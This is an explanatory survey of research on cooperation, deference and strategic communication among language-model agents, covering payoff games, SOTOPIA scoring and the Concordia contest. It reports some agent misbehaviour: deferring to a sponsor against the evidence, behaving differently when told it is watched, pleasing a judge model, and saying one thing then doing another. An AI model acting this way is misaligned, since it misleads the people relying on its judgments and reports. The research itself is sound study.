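# How roles, relationships and audiences change cooperation among language-model agents

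## The games and social concepts behind these experiments

Experiments on cooperation among language models place several models in a simulated social setting, such as a work team, a committee or a mock prison. Each participant is an agent, meaning a language model with a prompt, a record of past events and a set of actions, so that it can act over several turns. The experimenter changes a social condition, such as who holds power or who is watching, and measures whether the agents cooperate, give way to one another or bargain. The games come mostly from economics and the social settings from psychology.

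The same model can contribute to a group rarely or every time, depending on how the group is set up. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put agents in groups of five, gave each agent 20 tokens per round, and let it decide how many to put into a shared pool. When all five agents ran on xAI's Grok 3 and had no manager and no way to communicate, they contributed something 16% of the time. With a manager who could punish and reward them, they contributed every time. But the managed groups could also exchange messages, and Grok 3 groups that could exchange messages without a manager contributed 95% of the time, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the manager.

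### What an agent is made of

An agent is a model plus a harness, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues put it in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The harness is an ordinary computer program wrapped around the model. In the token game, a round goes roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt containing the rules, the agent's role, the state of the game and the history so far, including public messages and any private messages addressed to that agent.
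2. The model returns a block of text with named fields, among them its reasoning, its messages and a number of tokens.
3. The harness reads the number, works out everyone's earnings, adds the outcome to the history and starts again.

The model keeps nothing between calls. All the information an agent has about its partner, its past or its position comes from text the harness supplies, so if the harness leaves an event out of the history, the agent has no record of it.

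This is why most social manipulations in the field consist of a few sentences in the prompt. A role is a position in the scenario with its own powers, information or duties. Seyedin and colleagues' manager prompt lets the agent see each player's contribution, while workers see only the total. It also gives the manager ten tokens for punishing and ten for rewarding, and each token spent lowers or raises the target's earnings by three. This role is partly wording and partly code, since the harness deducts the tokens. A persona is only a written description of an agent's character, motives or background, such as a senior scientist who puts rigour ahead of speed.

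A tie is a relationship between two agents, which can be stated in the prompt or develop through their dealings. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which two coauthors disagree about submitting a manuscript. The tie is a short passage telling the junior coauthor that the senior one will soon chair the committee deciding on tenure. An audience is anyone, other than the agent's partner, who is said to see what the agent does. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, created an audience with a notice in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They wrote five versions of the notice, including one saying that university researchers were monitoring the session and one saying that nobody was, and kept the debate topic, model and number of rounds the same.

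When a treatment consists of only a few sentences, their exact wording matters a great deal. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to being told that their partner resembles them. They first used a single line giving a percentage of similarity to the opponent. In the models' reasoning, they found at least three incompatible interpretations of that line: a vague likeness in style or values, a chance that the two answers would be correlated, and a chance that both answers came from the same underlying distribution. Each interpretation implies a different best move, so the results would have averaged together responses to what were effectively different treatments. They rewrote the line until it referred plainly to how the two agents reason about a strategic problem.

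### Cooperation, deference and strategic communication

Cooperation means that an agent gives up something of its own to leave the group better off, such as by putting all 20 tokens into the pool. A cooperation rate is the share of decisions that count as cooperative, so interpreting it requires knowing which decisions count. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero. By that rule, groups running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% both when they could not talk and gave 10 tokens each, and when public messages doubled their contributions to 20.

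Deference means giving another agent's view or order more weight than the evidence for it warrants, because of who holds it or how many do. An agent persuaded by a good argument is not deferring. In Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' study, an agent on a promotion committee did defer. It still found the evidence for a candidate insufficient, but wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence."

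Strategic communication covers messages chosen for their effect on what others do, including promises, threats, concealment and deals. For example, a candidate for manager might privately offer a voter rewards in return for a vote. The word "strategic" describes a pattern in the outputs, whether or not anything like a human intention lies behind them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without consulting each other. The table gives the first player's points, then the second player's.

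| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more either way, so game theorists call it the strictly dominant action. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A social dilemma is a situation like this one, where each player gains by not cooperating although all do better if all cooperate.

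Some studies use different payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 3, 2, 1 and 0, which keeps the same ordering, but a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up only 1 point, compared with 2 in the table above. Cooperation rates from games with different payoffs are therefore not directly comparable.

### The public goods game

The token game that opened this section is a public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma stretched to more players and to graded choices. Five agents hold 20 tokens each. Whatever they contribute goes into a pool, which the harness multiplies by 1.6 and splits equally among all five, contributors or not. An agent's earnings are

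20 − (own contribution) + 1.6 × (total contributions) ÷ 5.

Each token put in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens. The contributor gets back 0.32, and the other 1.28 go to the rest of the group. Contributing a token therefore always leaves the giver 0.68 tokens worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 better off.

| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
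| --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 32 | – |
| Four of five | 25.6 | 45.6 |
| One of five | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| Nobody | – | 20 |

The second row shows the temptation to free-ride. Four players contribute everything, making a pool of 80 that grows to 128, and everyone receives 25.6 from it. The free-rider also keeps its original 20, so it ends up with 13.6 more than under full cooperation, while each of the others gets 6.4 less.

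### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If nobody contributes (the bottom row of the table), an agent that switches to contributing everything drops from 20 to 6.4. An agent loses 0.68 for each token it contributes, so zero contributions by everyone is an equilibrium. Full contribution is not, because any one agent can go from 32 to 45.6 by contributing nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperating alone falls from 1 to 0. In both games, every player does worse at the equilibrium than if all of them cooperated.

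Recent models mostly defect in one-shot social dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues ran four such games and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though it withheld in roughly 80% of its public goods decisions. Kundu and colleagues got the same result for eight of nine models in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with GPT-4o again the exception. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as surprisingly cooperative, but the experiments behind that description used Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and other models of that generation.

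Both 2026 studies told the agents to maximise their own points. Without an instruction like this, the payoffs might not represent what the agents are pursuing, and then there would be no dilemma to study. But the instruction also means that an agent that defects is doing as it was told, so the experiments cannot separate selfishness from obedience to the prompt.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium when a game is repeated. If the prisoner's dilemma continues after each round with probability *p*, and both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, cooperating throughout yields 3/(1 − *p*) on average. Defecting now yields 5 once and 1 per round after that, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) on average. Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. In the public goods game, where the corresponding payoffs are 32, 45.6 and 20, the threshold is about 0.53. Tewolde and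 colleagues set their continuation probability at 0.8, well above what cooperation requires in their games. Constant defection remains an equilibrium too, so repetition permits cooperation without guaranteeing it. If the players know which round is the last, the argument for cooperating fails in that round and then in each earlier one, so experimenters need to decide carefully whether to tell agents the number of rounds.

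Repetition may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games but kept giving half its tokens in Seyedin and colleagues' 20-round game. This is a guess, because the two studies also differ in group size and in whether an agent can contribute part of its endowment.

### The human experiments behind the designs

Some scenarios have no payoff table. Many of these borrow from social psychology, where researchers usually compare the same task under different social conditions.

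In 1951, Solomon Asch seated one student among seven actors and asked the group to match lines by length. On 12 of the 18 trials, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. Students who did the task without actors almost never erred, but those in the group went along with the actors about a third of the time, although roughly a quarter never did. Conformity dropped sharply when one actor gave the right answer, and also dropped when the student could write the answer down instead of saying it aloud. Language-model versions replace the actors with lines of text reporting what other agents answered. A decade later, Stanley Milgram's obedience studies replaced the majority with a single authority. In the first version, 65% of participants went on to the highest level of what they believed were electric shocks.

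Around 1970, Henri Tajfel tested how little it takes for people to form a group and favour it. He told schoolboys in Bristol that he had sorted them by a trivial trait, such as which of two painters they preferred, and asked them to divide money between other boys identified only by code number and group. The boys favoured their own group, even though the groups had no shared history and the boys gained nothing personally. The design suits language models because the group can be a single word in the prompt, which can be swapped without changing anything else.

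The Stanford prison study is a more doubtful model to copy. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. He stopped the study after six days of a planned two weeks and attributed the guards' cruelty to their situation. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier showed from the study's archive that the organisers had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners. If so, the study cannot separate the effect of being a guard from the effect of being told to act like a harsh one. An agent experiment has the same problem if its prompt casts an agent as a guard and adds that guards keep prisoners afraid.

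Repeating Asch's and Tajfel's experiments with language models also raises problems that the original studies didn't have. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that tests designed for people assume an embodied subject with a continuous self, and that published test materials can end up in a model's training data. A model that recognises Asch's line-matching task may conform heavily because it is reproducing the textbook account, which usually leaves out that most answers in the study defied the majority. A 2015 survey of 20 textbooks found only one that reported this.

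### Two purposes, two kinds of evidence

Some researchers want to predict how deployed agents will treat one another. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that this should be a field of its own. They say that studying a model's internals will not be enough, because behaviour also depends on the model's memory, tools, surroundings and past interactions. Studies with this aim need to resemble the deployment, with the same model versions, a similar harness, and prompts like those that real operators write. They don't need human data. Their findings also go out of date. Seyedin and colleagues describe theirs as properties of particular model versions, as of June 2026, under particular prompts.

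Others use agents as stand-ins for people, to test hypotheses where a human experiment would be expensive or impractical. This requires human results from the same design for comparison. People in public goods experiments typically begin by contributing around half of what they have. Current models' near-zero contributions in the one-shot games may be a valid finding about those models, but they make the models poor substitutes for people in that game, at least when the prompt tells them to maximise their own points. Matching the human average would not be enough. If every agent conformed on exactly a third of Asch's trials, the group would reproduce his headline figure but not the variation among his students, some of whom never yielded while others nearly always did. A good stand-in should also respond to the changes in a situation that affect people, such as one ally speaking up.

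### The order of the design choices

Whatever a study's purpose, its designer first chooses the scenario, which determines what the agents can do and what counts as cooperation. The designer then assigns roles and personas, and decides whether any role has authority over another, which raises the question of whether agents defer to superiors, experts or majorities. The next choices are the ties between agents, which include group labels, shared history and what each agent learns about its partner. The designer then decides who else is watching and which messages are public or private. The length of the run determines whether relationships stated in the prompt have time to change. The designer has to plan some of the checks on the result at the start, because nobody can add a missing control condition to a finished run.

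## Choosing a scenario

A researcher who wants to know whether agents cooperate more with a friend than with a stranger could use at least four kinds of scenario, which produce different evidence.

A payoff game with a cover story keeps the arithmetic of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma but presents it as a familiar situation, like two laboratories deciding whether to share their data. Each agent picks one of two actions and the harness looks up the points, so the friend condition can be a single added sentence. But the story itself can also influence the agents, since "share" sounds better than "withhold" whatever the points are. To measure this effect, a designer can run the same payoffs with neutral labels (option A and option B), and the same story with payoffs that remove the dilemma.

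A game with institutions adds rules that let agents change one another's earnings, or decide who may do so. Examples include fines, votes, contracts and the manager in Seyedin and colleagues' token game. The harness still calculates every outcome. Institutions tend to be introduced together, as the manager and the messages were in that game, which makes their separate effects hard to identify.

In a role-play episode, two agents each get a character and a goal that the other can't see, and they talk freely. Someone then has to grade the transcript. An open-ended society puts many agents in a shared place without a set task, and the researcher watches which ties and habits form. The agents in a society all influence one another, so for most statistical purposes one society is one observation, however many agents it has.

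| Scenario | Control | Realism | Scoring | Model calls per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff game with a cover story | High: one sentence can change while all else stays the same | Low: a few fixed actions | Exact, by code | 2 for a one-shot game between two agents |
| Game with institutions | High, if each rule has its own condition | Moderate | Exact for choices; messages need a reader | At least 100 for five agents over 20 rounds |
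| Role-play with private goals | Moderate: conversations wander | High for talk and tact | A human or model judge | Around 20, plus judging |
| Open-ended society | Low: early accidents shape later events | High in variety, uncertain in likeness to people | Measures the researcher has to devise | Thousands |

How realistic a scenario is depends on what the study is meant to represent. If a deployed agent submits a price every hour and never talks to its competitors, its situation is close to a payoff game, so a role-play about two shopkeepers would be a less realistic test than a payoff game.

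### How a SOTOPIA episode works

Much of the role-play research builds on an environment from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*. GPT-4 wrote most of the material, and the researchers checked it by hand and threw out a tenth of the scenarios. An episode goes as follows:

1. The experimenter picks one of 90 scenarios, which both agents can read. In one of them, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100 and another person is interested.
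2. The software draws two of 40 characters whose relationship suits the scenario. Each character has an occupation, a personality, moral values, a way of making decisions and a secret. With five pairs per scenario, there are 450 tasks.
3. Each agent receives its own profile and a private goal. The buyer's goal is to get the chair for $80, and the seller's is to get $90 for it.
4. The agents take turns. On each turn an agent can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when one of them leaves, or after 20 turns.
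5. A judge reads the transcript and gives each agent seven scores.

In SOTOPIA, the relationship between the characters also determines how much each agent knows about the other. Relatives, friends and romantic partners see each other's whole profile except the secret. Acquaintances see only the name, occupation, pronouns and some public information, and strangers see nothing. This makes sense as a simulation, but a researcher who compared the scores of friends and strangers would be mixing the effect of friendship with the effect of information. The comparison would also include the effect of the task, because many scenarios allow only certain relationships. A clean test would keep the scenario and the visible profile the same and change only the word for the relationship.

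The seven scores have different ranges. The last column below gives the 2023 correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings for characters played by models. A value of 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together.

| Score | Range | What the judge assesses | Correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal | 0.71 |
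| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost, now or later | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the tie got better or worse | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it acted naturally and in character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws | 0.33 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away what it wanted to hide | 0.22 |

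### What the overall score can hide

SOTOPIA's overall score is the unweighted average of the seven dimension scores. Because their ranges differ, its maximum is 40 ÷ 7, or 5.71, so a score of 3.9 is better than it looks.

Two hypothetical agents each negotiate with a partner. The first does well and stays on good terms with its partner. The second pushes harder, gets everything it wanted and extracts more information, but leaves its partner resentful.

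| | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 8 | 10 |
| Relationship | 2 | −3 |
| Finance | 3 | 3 |
| Social rules | 0 | 0 |
| Believability | 9 | 9 |
| Secrets | −2 | −2 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 7 |
| Sum | 24 | 24 |
| Average | 3.43 | 3.43 |

For a study of cooperation, these are opposite results with the same overall score. Something similar happens with real agents. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training a small model for SOTOPIA. On the hard scenarios, the paper's own method and an older one were nearly tied, with averages of 2.20 and 2.24. But the agent trained with the paper's method scored higher on goals (4.37 against 3.54) and made relationships slightly worse (−0.49), while the other agent improved them (+0.34).

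The measures of secret-keeping and following social rules have a different problem, a ceiling effect. Models from 2023 averaged between −0.07 and −0.14 on both, on scales that run from −10 to 0, so a real improvement couldn't show. Testing whether an audience makes agents more discreet would require scenarios that put agents under pressure to reveal the secret.

### SOTOPIA scores in 2025 and 2026

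In the original study, people outperformed GPT-4, the best model of the time. On the 20 hardest tasks, GPT-4 scored 4.85 for goals when it dealt with a person, and people dealing with GPT-4 scored 5.95. GPT-4 sometimes opened the bidding at its own target price of $454, while people started at $400, which left room to negotiate. These results are dated, and they aren't comparable with later "hard" scores because later papers use 14 hard scenarios with five pairs of characters each.

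Since then, researchers have increasingly used SOTOPIA to train agents. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to choose how much to reason before each reply. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) had the agent write a strategy before each reply and rewarded both the strategy and the reply. Gong and colleagues used a larger model to suggest shorter or better-aimed versions of a small model's replies. The table gives the goal scores from the three studies in this order.

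| Date | Agent | Partner | Judge | All scenarios | Hard scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | Itself | GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Itself | GPT-4o | 7.85 | 5.67 |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, before training | Itself | GPT-4o | 6.99 | 5.11 |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, after training | Itself | GPT-4o | 9.08 | 8.06 |
| August 2026 | Qwen 2.5 7B, before training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 6.71 | 5.90 |
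| August 2026 | Qwen 2.5 7B, after training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.78 | 7.65 |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.5 4B, before training | Untrained copy | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 4.33 | 3.46 |
| September 2026 | Qwen 3.5 4B, after training | Untrained copy | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 5.61 | 4.37 |

Scores are only comparable within one set-up. An agent trained by an earlier method, Sotopia-RL, appears in both 2026 studies. It scores 8.31 in Wang, Chong and colleagues' table and 4.79 in Gong and colleagues', which used a different judge and partner, so the lower score doesn't show that agents got worse between August and September.

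The partner alone can change a model's score a lot. The untrained Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.91 when it talked to itself and 6.71 when it talked to GPT-4o. The partner can also reverse the ranking of two models. Gong and colleagues trained one agent by plain imitation of the larger model's preferences. On the hard scenarios, this agent scored higher than the untrained model when both faced the same fixed partner (3.69 against 3.46), but lower when each was paired with itself (2.99 against 3.73). A score for a model's "social skill" is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the partner.

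The general-purpose models in these tables date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't show how the best models of late 2026 would do. Wang, Li and colleagues found that models built for long reasoning, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than GPT-4o on the hard scenarios. The researchers attributed this to poor attention to social goals and circular reasoning. But GPT-4o was also the judge, and may have scored its own style higher.

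Agents that score higher after training may have become better at social interaction, or only better at pleasing the judge. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first warning of this problem. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. On the hard tasks, GPT-4 then gave the trained model 5.71 for goals, almost level with GPT-4's own 5.89, while human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. Training had helped, but compared with the human raters, GPT-4 overrated the trained model by 1.4 points and itself by only 0.6.

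Later studies were more careful. Wang, Chong and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the rewards and GPT-4o for the final scores, so the agent never trained on ratings from the model that scored it. Wang, Li and colleagues asked three people to compare transcripts. They preferred the trained agent and found no sign that it was exploiting the judge's quirks. They compared it with agents trained in other ways, not with GPT-4o, so their judgments support the training method but don't show whether an 8-billion-parameter model handles people's goals better than GPT-4o does.

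A model trained on SOTOPIA is a poor choice for an experiment on how agents behave by default, because its training involved pursuing private goals. Wang, Yu and colleagues also trained their model with the same 40 characters that appear in the test, although in different scenarios.

Other researchers have extended the environment instead. *SocialVeil* (2026) adds barriers to communication, and *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests how agents manage private information among several parties. *SAVOIR* (2026) is another training method, which works out how much each utterance contributed to the result.

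### Concordia and its game master

In SOTOPIA, when an agent plays music, this only adds a line to the transcript. Concordia, an open-source framework, has a game master, a language model that acts like the referee in a tabletop role-playing game. An agent writes what it is trying to do in ordinary language. The game master decides what happens, narrates the event and tells each agent what it can observe. Agents can therefore attempt things that the designer never listed, and the attempts can fail. However, any mistakes the game master makes become facts of the simulated world.

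Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) ran a contest on this framework in late 2024 and describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so differences between the entries didn't come from the model. The teams wrote only the harness, including the agent's memory and the questions the model had to answer before acting.

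The contest had five families of scenarios:

| Family | Roles | Conflict of interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality show | Contestants who talk, then choose moves in small games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Each can gain by betraying what the group agreed |
| Pub coordination | Friends choosing where to spend the evening | Each has a favourite pub but wants company, and a pub may turn out to be closed |
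| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants | Each wants a better price, but without a deal nobody profits |
| Labour action | Workers, an organiser and a boss | A big enough strike raises everyone's wages, but a worker who stays at work gets paid today |
| State formation | Elders of two villages under threat from raiders, and influential villagers | Both villages need a joint defence, but each elder must also satisfy people at home |

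The organisers wanted to know how agents would treat partners they had never met. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 new ones with different places, times and numbers of players. Each agent played in two modes. In resident mode, copies of the agent made up most of the group and a few outsiders joined them. The outsiders followed fixed patterns, such as stubbornness, unconditional generosity, or cooperation only with those who cooperate. This mode tested whether the agent's way of cooperating would last when someone didn't go along with it. In visitor mode, one copy joined a group with established customs, to test whether the agent could pick them up.

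This two-way arrangement is worth using in much simpler studies too. If an agent plays only against copies of itself, high cooperation may result only from their similar reasoning.

### The contest results

The organisers built the scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains that others shared. They could then use an agent's individual result to measure its cooperation. A language model turned the game master's outcomes into numbers, and the organisers rescaled these so that 0 was the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 was the best.

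The average score was 0.426, which means that agents got a little less than halfway from the worst possible outcome to the best, not that they cooperated 43% of the time. Scores varied widely by scenario, and the average in one was almost 0.9. Only five entries did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. A requirement for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best entries differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion, and the weakest entries were poor at discouraging bad behaviour in others. In the transcripts, agents drifted from the task and made selfish choices. Several teams complained that their agents said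 one thing and then did another.

The organisers ranked the entries by Elo rating, the system from chess in which a player's rating rises when it beats others. The five best entries and the baseline then played one another, and the order changed a good deal. The entry that had led the first phase, with a rating of 1588, came last of the six with 1433, below the baseline. It chose a personality to counter each opponent. The winner, which had been fourth, looked for common ground among the other agents while also considering its own profit. These results suggest that a ranking against one set of partners may not hold against another. They don't establish that looking for common ground works better against capable partners than countering them does, because a comparison of two entries can't isolate the reason, and three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth of the six instead of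 last.

The 0.426 is out of date as a measure of ability. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes produced text that made no sense in the scenario. Several teams also said their agents had done much better in the practice phase, which suggests the teams had tuned them too closely to the public scenarios.

### Scoring by a judge or by payoffs

Payoff scoring gives the same choice the same score every time, and anyone with the logs can check it. But it covers only what the designer turned into points, so an agent that lies to its partner for three rounds and then cooperates earns as much as an honest one.

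A judge model can notice the lie, but its scores are much less reliable. Gong and colleagues gave identical dialogues to three judge models, whose average goal scores for the untrained agent were 4.33, 3.08 and 4.24. All three ranked the four methods in the same order on the full set of scenarios. On the hard scenarios they still ranked the same method first, but DeepSeek-v4-pro put the agent trained by imitation above the untrained one, and GLM-5.2 put it below. A judge model is therefore more useful for telling apart agents that differ a lot than for measuring small effects, which social manipulations often have. Judges that agree may still be inaccurate, because they may share the same biases. Gong and colleagues say that their check doesn't show agreement with people.

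In experiments on relationships or roles, the label can also bias the judge. If the transcript includes the label "old friends", the judge may rate the agents' relationship more kindly for that reason alone, and the label will seem to have changed the agents' behaviour. Removing the label before judging, along with any lines that reveal it, prevents this.

Often a designer can use both methods. In the chair scenario, the agents could haggle freely but enter any agreed price in a separate field. If they settle on $85, code can record that each missed its target by $5, whereas one judge might call that a success and another a failure. The designer then needs a judge only for questions that code can't answer, such as whether the buyer insulted the seller. The designer should pick a judge that is neither the agent's own model nor the source of its training rewards, keep its version fixed, and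 have people rate a sample of transcripts from every condition. One overall check against people's ratings isn't enough, because a judge may agree with people fairly well on goals but hardly at all on secrets (the 2023 correlations were 0.71 and 0.22).

### Matching the scenario to the question

A good rule is to use the simplest scenario in which the behaviour could happen and be recorded. A payoff game is enough to test whether agents give up more for a friend, since only the sentence describing the other player has to change, and hundreds of repetitions are inexpensive. Testing whether they would fine a friend for free-riding requires adding an institution that lets agents impose fines. Role-play is suited to testing whether an agent would tell a friend an unwelcome truth or keep the friend's secret from a third party, because both depend on conversation. An open-ended society is needed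 only to study whether agents would become friends at all.

If the simple version shows no effect, the designer can add one feature at a time, starting with the one that seems most likely to matter. For example, agents that ignore the word "friend" in a one-shot game may respond to it once they can talk to each other. Because nothing else has changed, the designer will know that talking made the difference.

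## Assigning roles and personas

Once the scenario is settled, the designer gives each agent a role and often a persona. The persona can conflict with the game's payoffs, if it has them. Suppose an agent plays a factory owner who loves the local river, in a game that rewards polluting. If the agent runs a clean factory, it may be following its persona, and raising the payoff for polluting might not change its behavior. A study of incentives that used this agent would then measure the effect of the persona instead.

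### The same games told as different stories

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four games, each presented in five different stories. The two players were chief executives choosing a business strategy, industry leaders choosing an environmental policy, diplomats at a summit, colleagues hoping for promotion, or friends choosing a code of conduct. Each game's points stayed the same in every story.

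| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect | What earns more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | Defecting |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | The opposite of the other player's choice |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | The same as the other player's choice |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Cooperating |

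Each model made 300 choices for every combination of game and story, and the three models differed in which mattered more.

GPT-3.5 responded more to the story. It mostly defected, even in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. When asked to explain such a choice, it treated 2 points as more than 3.

GPT-4 responded more to the game. It mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and mostly defected in the other two, except in the friendship story, where it cooperated in all four games. Strategic play could explain this pattern, but so could simply picking whichever option could earn 10.

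Llama 2's cooperation depended on both the story and the game, and somewhat more on the game. In the business, summit and promotion stories, it cooperated at a different rate in each game, so it distinguished between the games better than GPT-4 did.

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) cites this study as evidence that framing matters more than the structure of the game, but that was true only of GPT-3.5.

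The friendship result is hard to interpret because the stories also changed the agents' goals. The goal in the business prompt was to make the largest profit, while the goal in the friendship prompt was to do whatever would most benefit the friendship and fit the agent's values. GPT-4 explained its cooperation with a friend by writing that "our ultimate goal is to benefit the friendship," so it may just have been following its instructions. A version in which two friends each try to earn the most points would have separated the effect of the friendship from the effect of the goal.

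These models are long out of date, and they had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning first. But the design problem is still common.

### Personas against payoffs

Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied personas and payoffs separately. In their game, an industrialist decides whether to pollute, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign and a citizen whether to buy green products. All four agents run on the same model and choose once, without seeing one another's choices.

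The researchers built 53 scenarios, each with a story and a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices. In 41 of them, everyone making the green choice is a Nash equilibrium, for example because a carbon tax would wipe out a polluter's profits. In the other 12, the equilibrium is the selfish outcome, with pollution, no regulation, no campaign and cheap products. In one of these, a trade embargo has stopped clean production and polluting earns seven times its usual profit.

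Agents had either a persona of about two sentences or none, and they either saw the payoff table or had to guess the incentives from the story. With five repeats, each model played 205 green and 60 selfish games per condition. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an equilibrium.

| Scenarios | Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
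| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish | Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Selfish | Qwen2.5 7B | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Selfish | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish | Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | Qwen2.5 32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Green | Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Green | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Green | Mistral 7B | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |

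With personas and visible payoffs, none of the 240 selfish games reached the selfish equilibrium. Without personas, the two Qwen models reached it in 65% and 90% of games, but only when they could see the payoffs. Llama and Mistral didn't reach it in any condition, so their results can't show whether personas suppress it.

When the agents with personas could see the payoffs, none of the selfish games ended with four green choices either, so the agents must have made a mixture of choices. An equilibrium rate is a strict measure for a group of four. If each agent independently makes the equilibrium choice 90% of the time, the group reaches equilibrium only 66% of the time. If the activist always campaigned, the rate would be zero even if the other three always followed their payoffs. A study like this should therefore report each role's choices as well as the joint outcome.

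The paper also reports that over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were green. This is mostly a result of the design, because the selfish scenarios, where four green choices are not an equilibrium, produced almost no equilibria.

In the green scenarios without personas, showing Qwen2.5 32B the payoffs cut its equilibrium rate from 96.1% to 16.6%, even though the payoffs supported the green outcome. An agent that followed its payoffs shouldn't do this. The words "strategic game" in the prompt may have led the model to choose whatever sounded selfish. That would explain both the high rate in the selfish scenarios and the low rate in the green ones. So the 90% rate is weaker evidence that the model followed its payoffs than it seems.

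The comparison is also confounded. The prompt without a persona describes the agent as a player in a strategic game and adds an instruction to choose "based on the payoff information provided." Either removing the persona or adding this instruction could have produced the effect.

The agents without personas still had roles. Manoranjan and Gaikwad say that they kept the role labels in both conditions. The neutral prompt in their appendix uses a player number instead, but the action descriptions would still reveal the role, since only a government can impose regulation.

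The personas themselves contained goals. The activist's persona is about pressing for ambitious climate action, but the selfish scenarios reward the activist for staying quiet, and the persona doesn't specify which should come first. The industrialist's persona includes a preference for profitability, but one Qwen2.5 7B industrialist in an economic crisis chose clean production for long-term sustainability, which isn't in its persona. That agent couldn't see the payoffs, and it seems to have relied on the model's own idea of a responsible executive instead.

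Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tested seven versions of the personas. Some changed only the wording, some cut the persona to a bare label or exaggerated it into a stereotype, and one added an instruction to put the payoffs first. A typical scenario produced 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes across the versions, and some produced five. They attribute these differences to the wording, but their statistical test compared the models with one another, so it doesn't rule out random variation between runs.

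### When "selfish" agents cooperate more

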